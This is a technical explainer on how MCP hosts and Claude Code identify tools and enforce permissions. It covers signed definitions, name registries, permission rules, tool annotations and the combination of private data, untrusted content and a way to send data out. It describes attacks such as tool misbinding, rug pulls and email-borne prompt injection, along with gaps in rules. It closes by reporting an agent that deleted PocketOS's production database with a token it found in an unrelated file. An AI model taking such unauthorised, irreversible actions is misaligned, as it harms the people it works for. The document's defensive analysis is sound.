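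This remedy ensures that the call reaches the server the model selected, even if that server belongs to an attacker. To keep the model from selecting an attacker's server, the host also has to identify the provider that the user or the application's developers intend. The shop's developers could write code that shows the agent only their own server's tools whenever it handles a refund. The intended provider is harder to identify for a general-purpose assistant, because its users often ask for a result without naming a provider.

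The identifier also refers to a connection, not to whoever runs the server. If someone takes over an abandoned GitHub account and replaces a server's code, the host's record still looks correct.

### Signed and versioned definitions

ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is a proposed extension to MCP that would let a host check who published a tool definition and whether it has changed. The provider signs the whole definition, including the version number and the permissions the tool needs, with a private key. The host verifies the signature with the matching public key, which it must have obtained from a trusted source. An attacker who copies the text of the definition cannot produce the provider's signature without the private key.

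After the user approves a tool, the host stores its version and a hash of its definition. The host asks for approval again if the version changes. It also asks again if the hash changes but the version doesn't, which suggests tampering. The definition can also include a hash of the provider's API contract, the formal description of the interface behind the tool, so that a change to that interface requires a new version too.

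These checks cover the tool's definition but not the code that runs. ETDI requires a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but a dishonest provider can break that rule. The provider of the wallpaper tool could make it upload documents without changing the signed definition or the API contract, and the host would find nothing wrong. ETDI, which Bhatt and colleagues present as a defence against rug pulls, therefore detects only those that alter something the provider has signed.

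A valid signature also does not make a provider trustworthy or the right choice for a task. The attacker in the experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues could sign a tool under a different company name with a key registered to that company. If the host accepted the key, it would still show the model two suitable tools, and the model could choose the wrong one. Signatures help prevent this only if the host also enforces which provider may handle the request.

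Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that providers have to protect their keys, that hosts and servers both have to adopt the scheme before it is useful, and that every update can mean another approval request for the user. They published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they argue for its security without measuring how many attacks it stops.

### A public registry of names

Morrison's draft proposes a registry that would give each registered tool name a single public specification. The registry would belong to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which maintains lists of technical identifiers for the internet. An appointed expert would review each application. The first four names would go to Morrison's company. The draft, dated 9 August 2026, has one author and is not a standard. It expires on 10 February 2027.

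At present, two servers can both have a tool called `search` that takes different arguments. The draft is meant to ensure that servers offering the same registered name also offer the same capability. Under the draft, a host should compare a server's definition with the registered specification when it connects and reject a mismatch. This would catch many accidental collisions.

The draft specification would do little against a deliberate copy, because it is public and an attacker can follow it too. It also allows names without a company prefix for tools that several providers are meant to offer. Two servers' versions of such a tool would have the same name and compatible schemas by design. In the experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, misbinding rates were highest when names matched, schemas were compatible and descriptions also matched.

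Company prefixes such as `acme_` would receive some protection. The expert would treat the first company to use a prefix as its likely owner and turn away unrelated applicants who had not coordinated with that company. But Morrison notes that the registry cannot enforce ownership cryptographically. The expert controls only what enters the registry, so a server could still offer a tool called `acme_refund` without applying.

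## How Claude Code turns tool names into permissions

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. Its built-in tools include `Bash` for running shell commands, `Edit` for editing files and `WebFetch` for fetching web pages. MCP servers can add more tools, which appear under their prefixed names. Users and administrators control all of these tools with permission rules, each of which starts with a tool's name. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but it can't grant or withdraw access.

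A rule belongs to one of three lists. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. All three lists use the same basic forms:

| Form | Example | Calls it matches |
|---|---|---|
| `Tool` | `Bash` | Every shell command |
| `Tool(specifier)` | `Bash(npm run build)` | That exact command |
| `Tool(specifier)` | `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Fetches from that domain |
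| `mcp__server` or `mcp__server__*` | `mcp__puppeteer__*` | Every tool on the `puppeteer` server |
| `mcp__server__tool` | `mcp__puppeteer__puppeteer_navigate` | One tool on that server |

People also create rules by answering permission prompts. When Claude Code prompts for permission to run `npm test`, one option is to turn off future prompts for `npm test *`. A user who picks it saves an allow rule that also covers the command with extra arguments and applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

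### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. Suppose the shop from the earlier example connects its tool server under the name `shop` and an administrator writes these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["mcp__shop"],
    "allow": ["mcp__shop__orders_lookup"]
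  }
}
```

The order lookup stays blocked because the deny rule covers the whole server and Claude Code never reaches the allow rule. To permit only lookups, the administrator has to remove the server-wide deny rule, then either deny the other tools individually or let Claude Code prompt for approval before using them.

Claude Code's permission rules can come from the user's settings, the project's settings and the organisation's managed settings. If any of these denies a tool, no allow rule in the others can override the denial. This is inconvenient, but it makes the deny list easier to review because a reviewer doesn't have to search every file for exceptions.

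The order has not always held. Until 6 November 2026, Claude Code prompted when a session's ask rule named one exact command and a broader deny rule also covered it. Claude Code now refuses the call (Anthropic, 2026). A mod, an add-on that can take part in permission decisions, can still approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the computer has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. An organisation that relies on deny rules therefore has a reason to deploy managed settings.

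An agent may be able to make calls that its allow rules don't cover. A call that matches no rule goes to the session's permission mode, which may prompt the user, pass the call to a classifier or let it run. In an example from Anthropic's *Configure permissions* for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents that use the same kinds of rules, a developer allows only `Read` but selects the mode `bypassPermissions`. The agent can still run shell commands and edit files. Deny rules apply even in that mode. A developer who wants a fixed list of tools can combine allow rules with the mode `dontAsk`, which refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user.

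### Removing a tool or blocking some of its calls

A deny rule that consists only of a tool's name, such as `Bash` for the shell tool, removes that tool from the model's context, so the model plans its work without it. `Bash(*)` has the same effect. `EndConversation` is the only tool that a deny rule can't remove while others remain.

A scoped rule such as `Bash(rm *)`, which covers a command for deleting files, leaves the tool visible, but Claude Code blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. This form suits an agent that needs the shell to run tests but shouldn't delete anything. The drawback is that the restriction may become apparent only when a call fails, after the model has planned several steps around that call. The model may then try another way to get the same result.

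Removal also blocks calls to a tool whose definition the model has already seen, which hiding the definition alone would not do. If a user denies `Bash` in the middle of a session, the block applies from the model's next tool call.

### Wildcards in tool names

Deny and ask rules accept a wildcard anywhere in the tool's name. `mcp__*` in the deny list blocks every tool from every MCP server, and `*` blocks nearly everything. Allow rules accept a wildcard only after a literal server name, as in `mcp__github__get_*`. Claude Code skips allow rules such as `mcp__*` or `B*`.

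Claude Code accepts `mcp__*` in the deny list but requires allow rules to name a server. This difference makes sense because a wildcard also covers tools that don't exist when someone writes the rule. If a user denies `mcp__*` and later connects a new server, its tools stay blocked until the user changes the rule. If the allow list accepted `mcp__*`, all the new server's tools would run without a prompt, no matter who wrote them. Requiring the server's name limits an allow rule to a server its author had in mind.

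In *Item 49* of a guide to Claude Code, jakelin warns against allowing `mcp__*` because it would approve dangerous tools along with safe ones. Claude Code skips that rule, so the problem now arises mainly within a single server, where `mcp__shop__*` would approve refunds as well as lookups. jakelin suggests allowing a whole server only if it is read-only, and otherwise naming single tools. This is sensible, but a blanket allow for a read-only documentation server still carries some risk, although jakelin says it carries none. A server can announce new tools while it is connected, and Anthropic says Claude Code then fetches the updated list. The existing wildcard would cover any new tool that can write.

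### The servers `reports` and `reports__v2`

Double underscores in prefixes can also make permission rules ambiguous. Anthropic documents an example with two servers called `reports` and `reports__v2`. If `reports__v2` has a tool called `export`, its full name is `mcp__reports__v2__export`, which could also refer to a tool called `v2__export` on `reports`.

Claude Code resolves the ambiguity differently for each kind of rule:

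| Rule | As an allow rule | As a deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__reports` | Covers `reports` but not `reports__v2` | Covers both servers |
| `mcp__reports__v2` | Covers no tool on `reports__v2` | Covers every tool on `reports__v2` |
| `mcp__reports__v2__*` | Covers every tool on `reports__v2` | Covers every tool on `reports__v2` |

In both columns, Claude Code picks the interpretation that gives the agent less access. When it refuses a call by mistake, the user can usually see that the tool doesn't work and easily fix the rule, but a mistaken approval produces no message, and the call may have deleted or sent something before anyone notices.

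The same preference appears elsewhere in the system, wherever one call can be described in more than one way:

- A symbolic link is a file that points to another file. An allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does.
- When the model joins several shell commands into one call, every part needs permission, but one denied part is enough to block the call.
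- Cowork, a feature of the Claude Desktop app, runs shell commands through a separate tool called `mcp__workspace__bash`. A deny rule for `Bash` also blocks that tool, but an allow rule for `Bash` doesn't approve it.
- A project's settings file can contain allow rules, which take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Its deny rules apply immediately.

Erring towards refusal can block tools that a team still needs. A team that has replaced the `reports` server with `reports__v2` might deny `mcp__reports` to retire the old server and block the new one too. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each tool on `reports` or renaming one of the servers. Renaming is better because separate rules would miss any tool that the old server adds later. The cautious treatment of allow rules is useful only if a call that matches no rule gets some further check. In `bypassPermissions` mode,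 the call would run anyway.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent, stopped splitting tool names at separators in version 0.121.0, according to *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (Vaughan, 2026). Claude Code could do the same internally, but its users would still write each rule as a single string, which Claude Code would still have to interpret.

### When a name covers a different server

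Claude Code replaces dots, spaces and other special characters in a server's name with underscores. The rule for a server configured as `my.server` is therefore `mcp__my_server__*`, the same as for a server configured as `my_server`.

If a user had both servers, the same rule would match both. Denying one would also deny the other, which is only a nuisance, but allowing one would also allow the other. In the `reports` case, the host can still interpret an allow rule narrowly because the two servers' names differ. Here the names are already the same when the host applies the rule. If the two servers also had a tool with the same name, the full tool names would be identical, and the host would need to reject one or add something to tell them apart, such as a number or a short hash of the original name.

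Claude Code makes this collision less likely by restricting server names. Anthropic says servers added with the `claude mcp` commands can have only letters, numbers, hyphens and underscores in their names. The import from Claude Desktop skips servers whose names contain other characters, and it adds a number to a server's name if that name is already in use.

Servers from different plugins can also end up with the same prefix, because Claude Code joins a plugin's name to its server's name with a single underscore. For example, a plugin called `team` with a server called `ops_db` gets the prefix `mcp__plugin_team_ops_db__`, and so does a plugin called `team_ops` with a server called `db`.

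A rule can also come to cover a different server while its text stays the same. If a user defines a server called `github` for all projects and one project defines its own `github` at another address, Claude Code uses the project's definition there. The user's allow rules for `mcp__github__...` then apply to the server at the new address. Claude Code asks before it uses a server from a project's shared configuration, and it warns if the same name has different addresses in different places. But it can't ask in non-interactive runs, so it loads the project's servers without approval. For such runs, Anthropic describes ways to block a named server or exclude all the project's settings.

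The opposite problem is that one server can have several names. A server called `database-tools` has the prefix `mcp__database-tools__` if the user adds it directly, but `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_database-tools__` if it comes with the plugin `my-plugin`. Servers connected through the claude.ai website have a prefix starting with `mcp__claude_ai_`. A deny rule for one of these names doesn't cover the others. Organisations can also allow or block servers by web address, which is a better way to ban a particular service than a rule that depends on how each user installed the server.

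### Whether `get_` means reading

Anthropic gives `mcp__github__get_*` as an example of an allow rule that matches a server's `get_` tools. Claude Code compares only the characters of the name, so the rule could let a tool make changes without prompting the user, even though it appears to approve only reading. Whoever named the tools decided which ones start with `get_`, and MCP does not require those tools to be read-only.

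Suppose the shop's tool server has a tool called `get_return_label`, which buys a postage label from a courier and returns it as a file. The name is reasonable, since the agent does get a label, and the developer may not have meant to deceive anybody. But every call costs the shop a few pounds, and the rule `mcp__shop__get_*` would let the agent buy labels without anyone's approval.

An administrator can limit the risk by checking what each `get_` tool does and allowing the tools by their full names. Claude Code then prompts the user before running a tool added later. The wildcard saves that work, but the administrator has to trust the server's developer to follow the naming convention now and in every later version.

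Naming conventions also change. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged 13 tools on its MCP server into four, each with a `method` argument that selects the operation:

| Earlier tools | New tool | Values of `method` |
|---|---|---|
| `get_issue`, `get_issue_comments`, `list_labels` for an issue, `list_sub_issues` | `issue_read` | `get`, `get_comments`, `get_labels`, `get_sub_issues` |
| `create_issue`, `update_issue` | `issue_write` | `create`, `update` |
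| `add_sub_issue`, `remove_sub_issue`, `reprioritize_sub_issue` | `sub_issue_write` | `add`, `remove`, `reprioritize` |
| Four tools for creating, submitting and deleting reviews of code changes | `pull_request_review_write` | `create`, `submit_pending`, `delete_pending` |

After the merger, `mcp__github__get_*` no longer approved reading an issue, because `issue_read` doesn't start with `get_`, but this only caused more permission prompts. A more serious problem was that denying `mcp__github__delete_*` no longer blocked deleting a pending review. The rule had covered `delete_pending_pull_request_review`, but deletion was now one method of a tool whose name ends in `write`. The new names separate reading from writing more clearly than the old ones, but they no longer distinguish creating from deleting.

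### Rules that match nothing

The administrator in that example would probably get no warning. At startup, Claude Code warns about deny and ask rules whose tool name matches no known tool, to catch typos. But it exempts names that contain an underscore, and every MCP tool's full name begins with `mcp__`, so a misspelt or outdated deny rule for an MCP tool can remain in a settings file without blocking anything.

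A rule for a built-in tool can also fail because it uses the wrong name. The tool that Claude Code displays as "Stop Task" is called `TaskStop` in rules, and a rule with the displayed label doesn't match. Claude Code warns about this mistake in deny and ask rules. Someone who wants to protect a folder might deny `Write(docs/**)`, since Claude Code has a tool called `Write`. Claude Code accepts that rule but never applies it, because it checks all edits against rules for `Edit`. The correct form is `Edit(docs/**)`.

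In each case, the settings file appears to provide a protection that doesn't exist. Reading the file won't reveal this, so an administrator should test each new deny rule with a harmless call that it ought to block, and repeat the test after the server or Claude Code changes.

### What a rule can require of the arguments

A rule for `mcp__shop__orders_refund` applies to refunds of any amount. Anthropic added the form `Tool(param:value)`, which matches arguments, in Claude Code version 2.1.178 in June 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.178 Major Updates* (2026). The form works only in deny and ask rules. Anthropic explains that one acceptable argument doesn't show that the whole call is safe, so matching it shouldn't be enough to approve the call.

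For MCP tools the form is limited further. A user can pass such a deny rule as an option when starting Claude Code:

```
--disallowedTools "mcp__github__pull_request_review_write(method:delete_pending)"
```

This restores the distinction that the tool names lost when GitHub merged the tools. But if an administrator puts the same rule in a settings file, where a team would normally keep its shared rules, Claude Code skips it and lists it as invalid.

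Rules also compare values as text. `amount:40` matches a refund of exactly £40, and `amount:5*` matches 5, 50 and 5000 but not 60. No pattern of this kind can express "more than £50". A rule never matches an argument the model leaves out, so if a refund tool treated a missing amount as a full refund, a rule about `amount` would have no effect on that call. A rule also cannot examine a value nested inside another argument.

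To enforce a £50 limit, the shop would need a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. A hook receives the call and can apply any logic its author writes, including a numerical comparison. It can block a call that an allow rule would approve, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. If a hook fails, the action goes ahead by default. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting to the Agent SDK that blocks the action instead.

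### Why a rule about shell commands is not a boundary

The name `Bash` covers everything a user can do from a command line, so a rule isn't much use unless it checks the command itself. Claude Code splits joined commands and checks each part, ignoring certain wrappers that only run another command. It asks the user about commands it can't fully parse, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

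A rule for shell commands matches the text of a command, not what the command does. The shell is a programming language, so many different commands can have the same effect, and no practical list of patterns covers them all. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule still helps against ordinary mistakes, where the model writes the command in the usual way. It is much weaker if injected text steers the model, or if the model tries a different command after one is refused.

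Broad allow patterns can also match more than the people who write them intend. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample allow list. The pattern was meant to match commands for the version-control program git that end in `main`, the usual name for a project's principal branch. But the wildcard also matches any options placed before the git operation, and some options change what git runs. Claude Code has warned about this kind of rule at startup since version 2.1.246, released in August, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026). Ordinary users will also write rules that are broader than they look, since the product's own documentation contained one.

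When a restriction has to hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. The limits also apply to any program a command starts, so they don't depend on how the model words the command. By default, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if the user has an ask rule for all of `Bash`. Ask rules for particular commands still apply.

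The sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools. Once Claude Code sends a refund call, only the server's own checks and the scope of its payment key limit what the call can do.

### GitHub's toolsets

GitHub's MCP server lets users control access by toolset, a group of related tools that GitHub has defined, such as `repos`, `issues` or `pull_requests`. According to GitHub's documentation, users of the remote server select toolsets in the URL or a request header, and users of the local version do so with a startup option or an environment variable. The keyword `all` turns on every toolset, and `default` turns on a standard selection.

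An earlier GitHub README shows that every toolset was on by default in mid-2025. By that October, only five were. In December, GitHub (2025) also let users select individual tools. They could, for example, turn on all of `pull_requests` and add only `issue_write` from `issues`. The main reason for the change was to save space in the model's context. GitHub found that loading 3 to 10 commonly used tools took roughly 60% to 90% less space than loading the default toolsets.

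A toolset handles renamed tools better than a wildcard in a permission rule does. GitHub can rename a tool and keep it in the same toolset, but `mcp__github__get_*` stops matching if the new name doesn't start with `get_`. However, GitHub groups tools by subject, so `issues` contains both `issue_read` and `issue_write`. A user who wants an agent to read issues without changing them has to select individual tools or use the server's separate read-only mode. With either toolsets or wildcards, the user also relies on GitHub's judgment, since GitHub decides which tools belong in a toolset and which names start with `get_`.

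The two controls can be combined. Toolset settings determine which tools the server offers, so Claude Code never receives the definitions of the others. Claude Code's rules then determine which of the remaining tools need the user's approval. For example, a user could turn on the `issues` toolset, allow `mcp__github__issue_read` and put `mcp__github__issue_write` in the ask list. The agent could then read issues without approval, but would need it to create or update one.

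## Labels that say whether a tool changes anything

A rule that allows every `get_` tool relies on how developers name their tools. Since its March 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has also let developers describe a tool's behaviour directly, in optional labels called annotations. An honest developer would use one to show that `get_return_label`, the tool from the previous section that buys postage, changes something. A host could then use the annotation instead of the name.

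### Four hints and their defaults

Annotations consist of a display title and four true-or-false values. All of them count as hints in the Model Context Protocol schema, which sets a default for each of the four values. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the protocol's blog, match each hint with a decision that a host could base on it:

| Hint | Meaning of `true` | Default | Decision for the host |
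|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | `false` | Whether to skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | `true` | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | `false` | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | `true` | Whether to treat the output as untrusted |

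The destructive and idempotent hints matter only if `readOnlyHint` is false.

A host that follows the defaults treats a tool with no annotations as one that changes state, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside parties. It therefore treats an unlabelled weather lookup the same way as an unlabelled tool that deletes a database. Each default applies separately, so setting only `readOnlyHint: false` leaves `destructiveHint` at `true`.

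Dumbris (2026) argues in *Deep Dive*, an article about a product called MCPProxy, that these cautious defaults were meant to encourage developers to label their tools but have failed, since most servers have no annotations. Dumbris gives no count, but even the MCP project's own example server, Everything, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

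*Class ToolAnnotations*, a page in Model Context Protocol's C# documentation, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system. Unlike web developers' definition of a "safe" request, this definition makes no exception for log entries. Read literally, it would exclude a tool that looks up an order and records who viewed it.

### Labelling the refund tool

The shop's developer could add these annotations to `orders_refund`:

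```json
"annotations": {
  "title": "Refund an order",
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The first three hints follow from what a refund does: it moves money, overwrites nothing and pays out again if repeated.

The last value is a judgment call, but `true` is the better choice on the advice of Hungerford and colleagues. They note that "external" can mean anything outside a company's network or beyond one machine, and they consider it safest to treat whatever a tool regards as external as a possible source of untrusted content. The argument for `false` is that the C# page describes an open-world tool as one that can interact with an unpredictable or changing set of entities, and the refund tool contacts a single payment company.

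`destructiveHint: false` is accurate, but a host that asks for approval only before destructive calls would pay refunds without asking anyone. The hint doesn't cover effects that are merely hard to reverse, though it is easy to assume it does. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy sorts tools into three groups and describes those that change things without being destructive as "mutating but recoverable". A refund or a sent email would fall into that group, but neither is recoverable. Dumbris mentions that MCP contributors have discussed adding a `reversibleHint`, which would fill the gap. For now, the shop's host should ask before every call that isn't read-only, or the administrator should write an ask rule for the refund tool by name.

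### The argument over untrusted labels

A tool's annotations, like the rest of its definition, come unverified from its server, so the server's operator can set `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while contributors were reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered how a host would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, which records the exchange, describes the outcome as a compromise. Every annotation became a hint, hosts have to treat hints as untrusted by default, and each host decides how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the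 server.

The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. They are already the most cautious values on all four points, so a label can only make a host less careful. A host that applies the defaults strictly therefore loses no protection by ignoring an untrusted server's hints, but believing them could cause it serious harm.

Hungerford and colleagues make an exception for the title, arguing that the worst outcome is a bad display name. This seems too generous. The Model Context Protocol schema ranks the title above the tool's name for display, so a misleading title may be all a person sees in an approval prompt.

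Annotations are useful mainly when the host has reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own tool servers behind a login knows who wrote the labels. Its host could run tools marked read-only without asking the user and show a confirmation dialog before running those marked destructive. The labels could also be used by a policy engine, a program that checks proposed calls against written rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The engine can tolerate some wrong labels if it compares them with other evidence.

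Few hosts make such distinctions. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it, so a server found online an hour ago gets the same trust as the company's own. They also report that, as of March 2026, no MCP host let users filter tools by annotation or displayed the annotations in approval prompts. They attribute the uneven use partly to disagreement among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies want more labels than the protocol has.

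### Hints and contracts

Hungerford and colleagues distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. If a proposed label is valuable only when it is true, they would put the guarantee elsewhere, such as in the authorization system or the environment where the code runs. For example, a company that must be certain a tool can't send data out needs network controls or a sandbox.

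By this test, `readOnlyHint` is a borderline case. A host that skips the approval prompt because of the hint is treating it somewhat like a contract, since skipping is safe only if the tool really is read-only. The risk is small if something more reliable than the label also limits what the tool can do. The shop's parcel-tracking agent could run every tool marked read-only without asking, provided its server holds a key that can't pay refunds. If a refund tool were wrongly marked read-only, the payment service would refuse its request.

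GitHub's MCP server uses both kinds of control. Its read-only mode removes every tool that doesn't have `readOnlyHint: true`. Morrow (2026), the developer who leads work on the server, said in the talk *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that roughly 17% of users turned this mode on. That share is notable because Morrow also found that most people never changed the default settings. GitHub had to build the mode into its own server because hosts offered no such filter.

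Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a test in which read-only mode removed `create_repository` from the tool list, and a direct call to it returned an "unknown tool" error. The source code treats a tool as read-only only if it has annotations and the read-only hint is true, so the mode also removes any tool that a developer forgot to label. Users can't override the mode by explicitly requesting a write tool.

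Spahr-Summers's objection is weaker here because GitHub is reading labels that its own developers wrote. But if one of them mistakenly marked a write tool as read-only, the filter would let it through. Classmethod's author therefore suggests combining the mode with a token of limited scope.

With a classic personal access token, GitHub's server also looks up the token's scopes at startup and hides tools that need scopes the token lacks, according to GitHub (2026). With the newer fine-grained tokens, it shows all the tools, and GitHub's API refuses any action the token doesn't permit. That refusal is a contract in Hungerford and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the tool.

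### A proxy that derives permissions from labels

MCPProxy, the product Dumbris writes about, is a proxy between agents and tool servers that sorts calls into read, write and destructive types according to the tools' annotations. An administrator gives each agent a token that lists the types it may use. For example, a reporting agent might be allowed to make only read calls, and only on two servers. The agent has to state the type when it calls a tool, and in strict mode the proxy blocks the call if the stated type doesn't match the annotations.

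Dumbris presents the sorting as faithful to MCP's pessimistic defaults, but it is milder in two cases:

| Annotations on the tool | Type in MCPProxy | Type implied by MCP's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Read | Read |
| `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: false` | Write | Write |
| `readOnlyHint: false` and nothing else | Write | Destructive |
| None | Write | Destructive |
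| `destructiveHint: true` | Destructive | Destructive |

The reporting agent is safe either way, since it can't make write calls. The difference affects agents that may write but not destroy data. MCPProxy lets such an agent call an unlabelled tool that deletes customer records. Labelling that tool honestly would make it harder to use, even though the defaults were meant to encourage honest labelling. One practical argument for the milder rule is that so many servers are unlabelled that the strict rule would block most of their tools for any agent without permission to destroy data.

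The proxy enforces its tokens reliably only if the labels are right. If a server's operator marks a deletion tool as read-only, the reporting agent can call it. Labels can also change after an administrator has reviewed a server. MCPProxy computes a hash of each tool's definition to detect changes, but in March 2026 that hash left out the annotations. Dumbris acknowledges this gap, giving the example of a tool that goes from read-only to destructive. A change from destructive to read-only is more dangerous, because it would let agents with fewer permissions call the tool.

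### Why the risk depends on the other tools

Even accurate labels on individual tools may not reveal a danger that comes from combining them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Hungerford and colleagues apply the idea to MCP, where users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. "Session" here means one conversation in the host, since the July 2026 revision of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions, according to its change list.

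Suppose a user asks an office assistant to find last month's invoices with a tool called `search_emails`. The search returns private messages, along with an email from a stranger that contains a hidden instruction. This one tool therefore provides two of the capabilities, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. If the model follows the instruction, it may give the user a distorted answer, but it can't send the invoices to the stranger. Once the user connects a second server with a `send_email` tool, it can, even though `search_emails` and its annotations haven't changed.

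The annotations also fail to separate tools that differ in this respect. The table adds a web search for comparison and assumes that developers take the cautious view of what counts as open-world:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Reads private data | Sees untrusted content | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `web_search` | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes | Only in the search query |
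| `send_email` | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The email search and the web search have identical labels, but only the email search reads private data. A host that skips prompts for read-only tools and asks only before destructive calls would run all three without asking, including the email that sends the invoices out. `openWorldHint` is the most useful of the four hints here, but it doesn't show whether data comes in, goes out or both.

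One remedy is for the host to track what the session has already seen. The Model Context Protocol post cites a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested treating a session as tainted once it has taken in untrusted content, then blocking any action that could send data out or requiring the user's explicit approval. The assistant could still search the mailbox freely, but would then need the user's consent to send anything. This is inconvenient for someone who uses the assistant mainly to answer emails. Morrow regards the underlying conflict as unresolved, because a useful agent needs both information and the ability to act.

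Another remedy is to remove one of the capabilities. GitHub's server has an optional Lockdown mode for public repositories, which lets the agent read only content from people with push access (permission to change the code). According to GitHub, a request to read an outsider's issue returns an error. This prevents outsiders from using issues to give the agent instructions, but the agent also can't help with their bug reports.

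A host also has to account for tools that didn't come from MCP. Researchers demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Hungerford and colleagues identify the code-running tool as the key component, and it would have been just as dangerous if it had been built into the host.

MCPProxy shows how hard it is to detect the combination from existing hints. Dumbris describes using annotations to detect when a session has all three capabilities, but the method treats only tools that aren't read-only as having access to private data. It would therefore miss `search_emails`, which is read-only.

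### Proposals for new labels

Several proposals would extend the vocabulary. The table lists the latest status recorded for each, from the March post and from Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which dates from 20 April 2026:

| Proposal | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Labels that apply to one particular call | Draft, April |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Draft, April |
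| SEP-1984 | A broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft, April |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft, April |
| SEP-1487, SEP-1560, SEP-1561 | `trustedHint`, `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal, March |

The charter set up an interest group, led by Morrow and by Robert Reichel of OpenAI, to consider these proposals together. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them, and its charter left the meeting schedule undecided. The protocol's July 2026 revision did not change tool annotations.

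SEP-1862 proposes a way to label tools that perform several operations. GitHub's `pull_request_review_write` can create a review or delete one, and a fixed label has to describe the most destructive operation, so a host may warn about deletion when the agent is only creating a review. As gyorgy explains the proposal, the host would send the server the intended arguments before the call and receive labels for that specific operation. In the meantime, gyorgy advises developers to write a separate tool for each action. That keeps the labels accurate, but it goes against Anthropic's advice to combine related operations and adds tool definitions to the model's context.

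SEP-1913, written by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, would label data as well as tools. According to Morrow's summary on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the proposal includes markers for sensitive and private data and rules for carrying them through a session. Individual items in a result could have their own labels, so a mail server could mark each message that `search_emails` returns, and the host could refuse to pass private ones to an open-world tool. This comes much closer to describing Willison's combination than the present hints do.

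Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, raised a more basic objection to an early draft of SEP-1984. He couldn't see how the new labels would change a host's behavior. A company that controls both host and server doesn't need to wait for agreement on labels, because tool definitions already have a `_meta` field for private additions. The shop could use it to mark refunds as irreversible and program its own host to ask before issuing one, though other hosts would ignore the mark.

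None of these proposals would expose a dishonest server, as gyorgy points out, because the server would also supply the new labels. Stacklok (2026), which runs a registry of MCP servers, proposes that the registry compare the labels with the source code. Customers could then apply the lenient rules only to servers that passed. The company has a product to sell, and its post describes the comparison as a next step in one place and as something it already does in another. The idea is sound for servers that customers run themselves from the reviewed code. The operator of a remote server, however, can change the code after the review, and customers cannot directly see which version is running.

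## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database by sending a request from the command line to the API of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. It didn't use a tool made for deleting databases, so nobody could have seen the danger from a tool's name or annotation.

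### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the storage that holds a service's data. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The core of the agent's request was one line:

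```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

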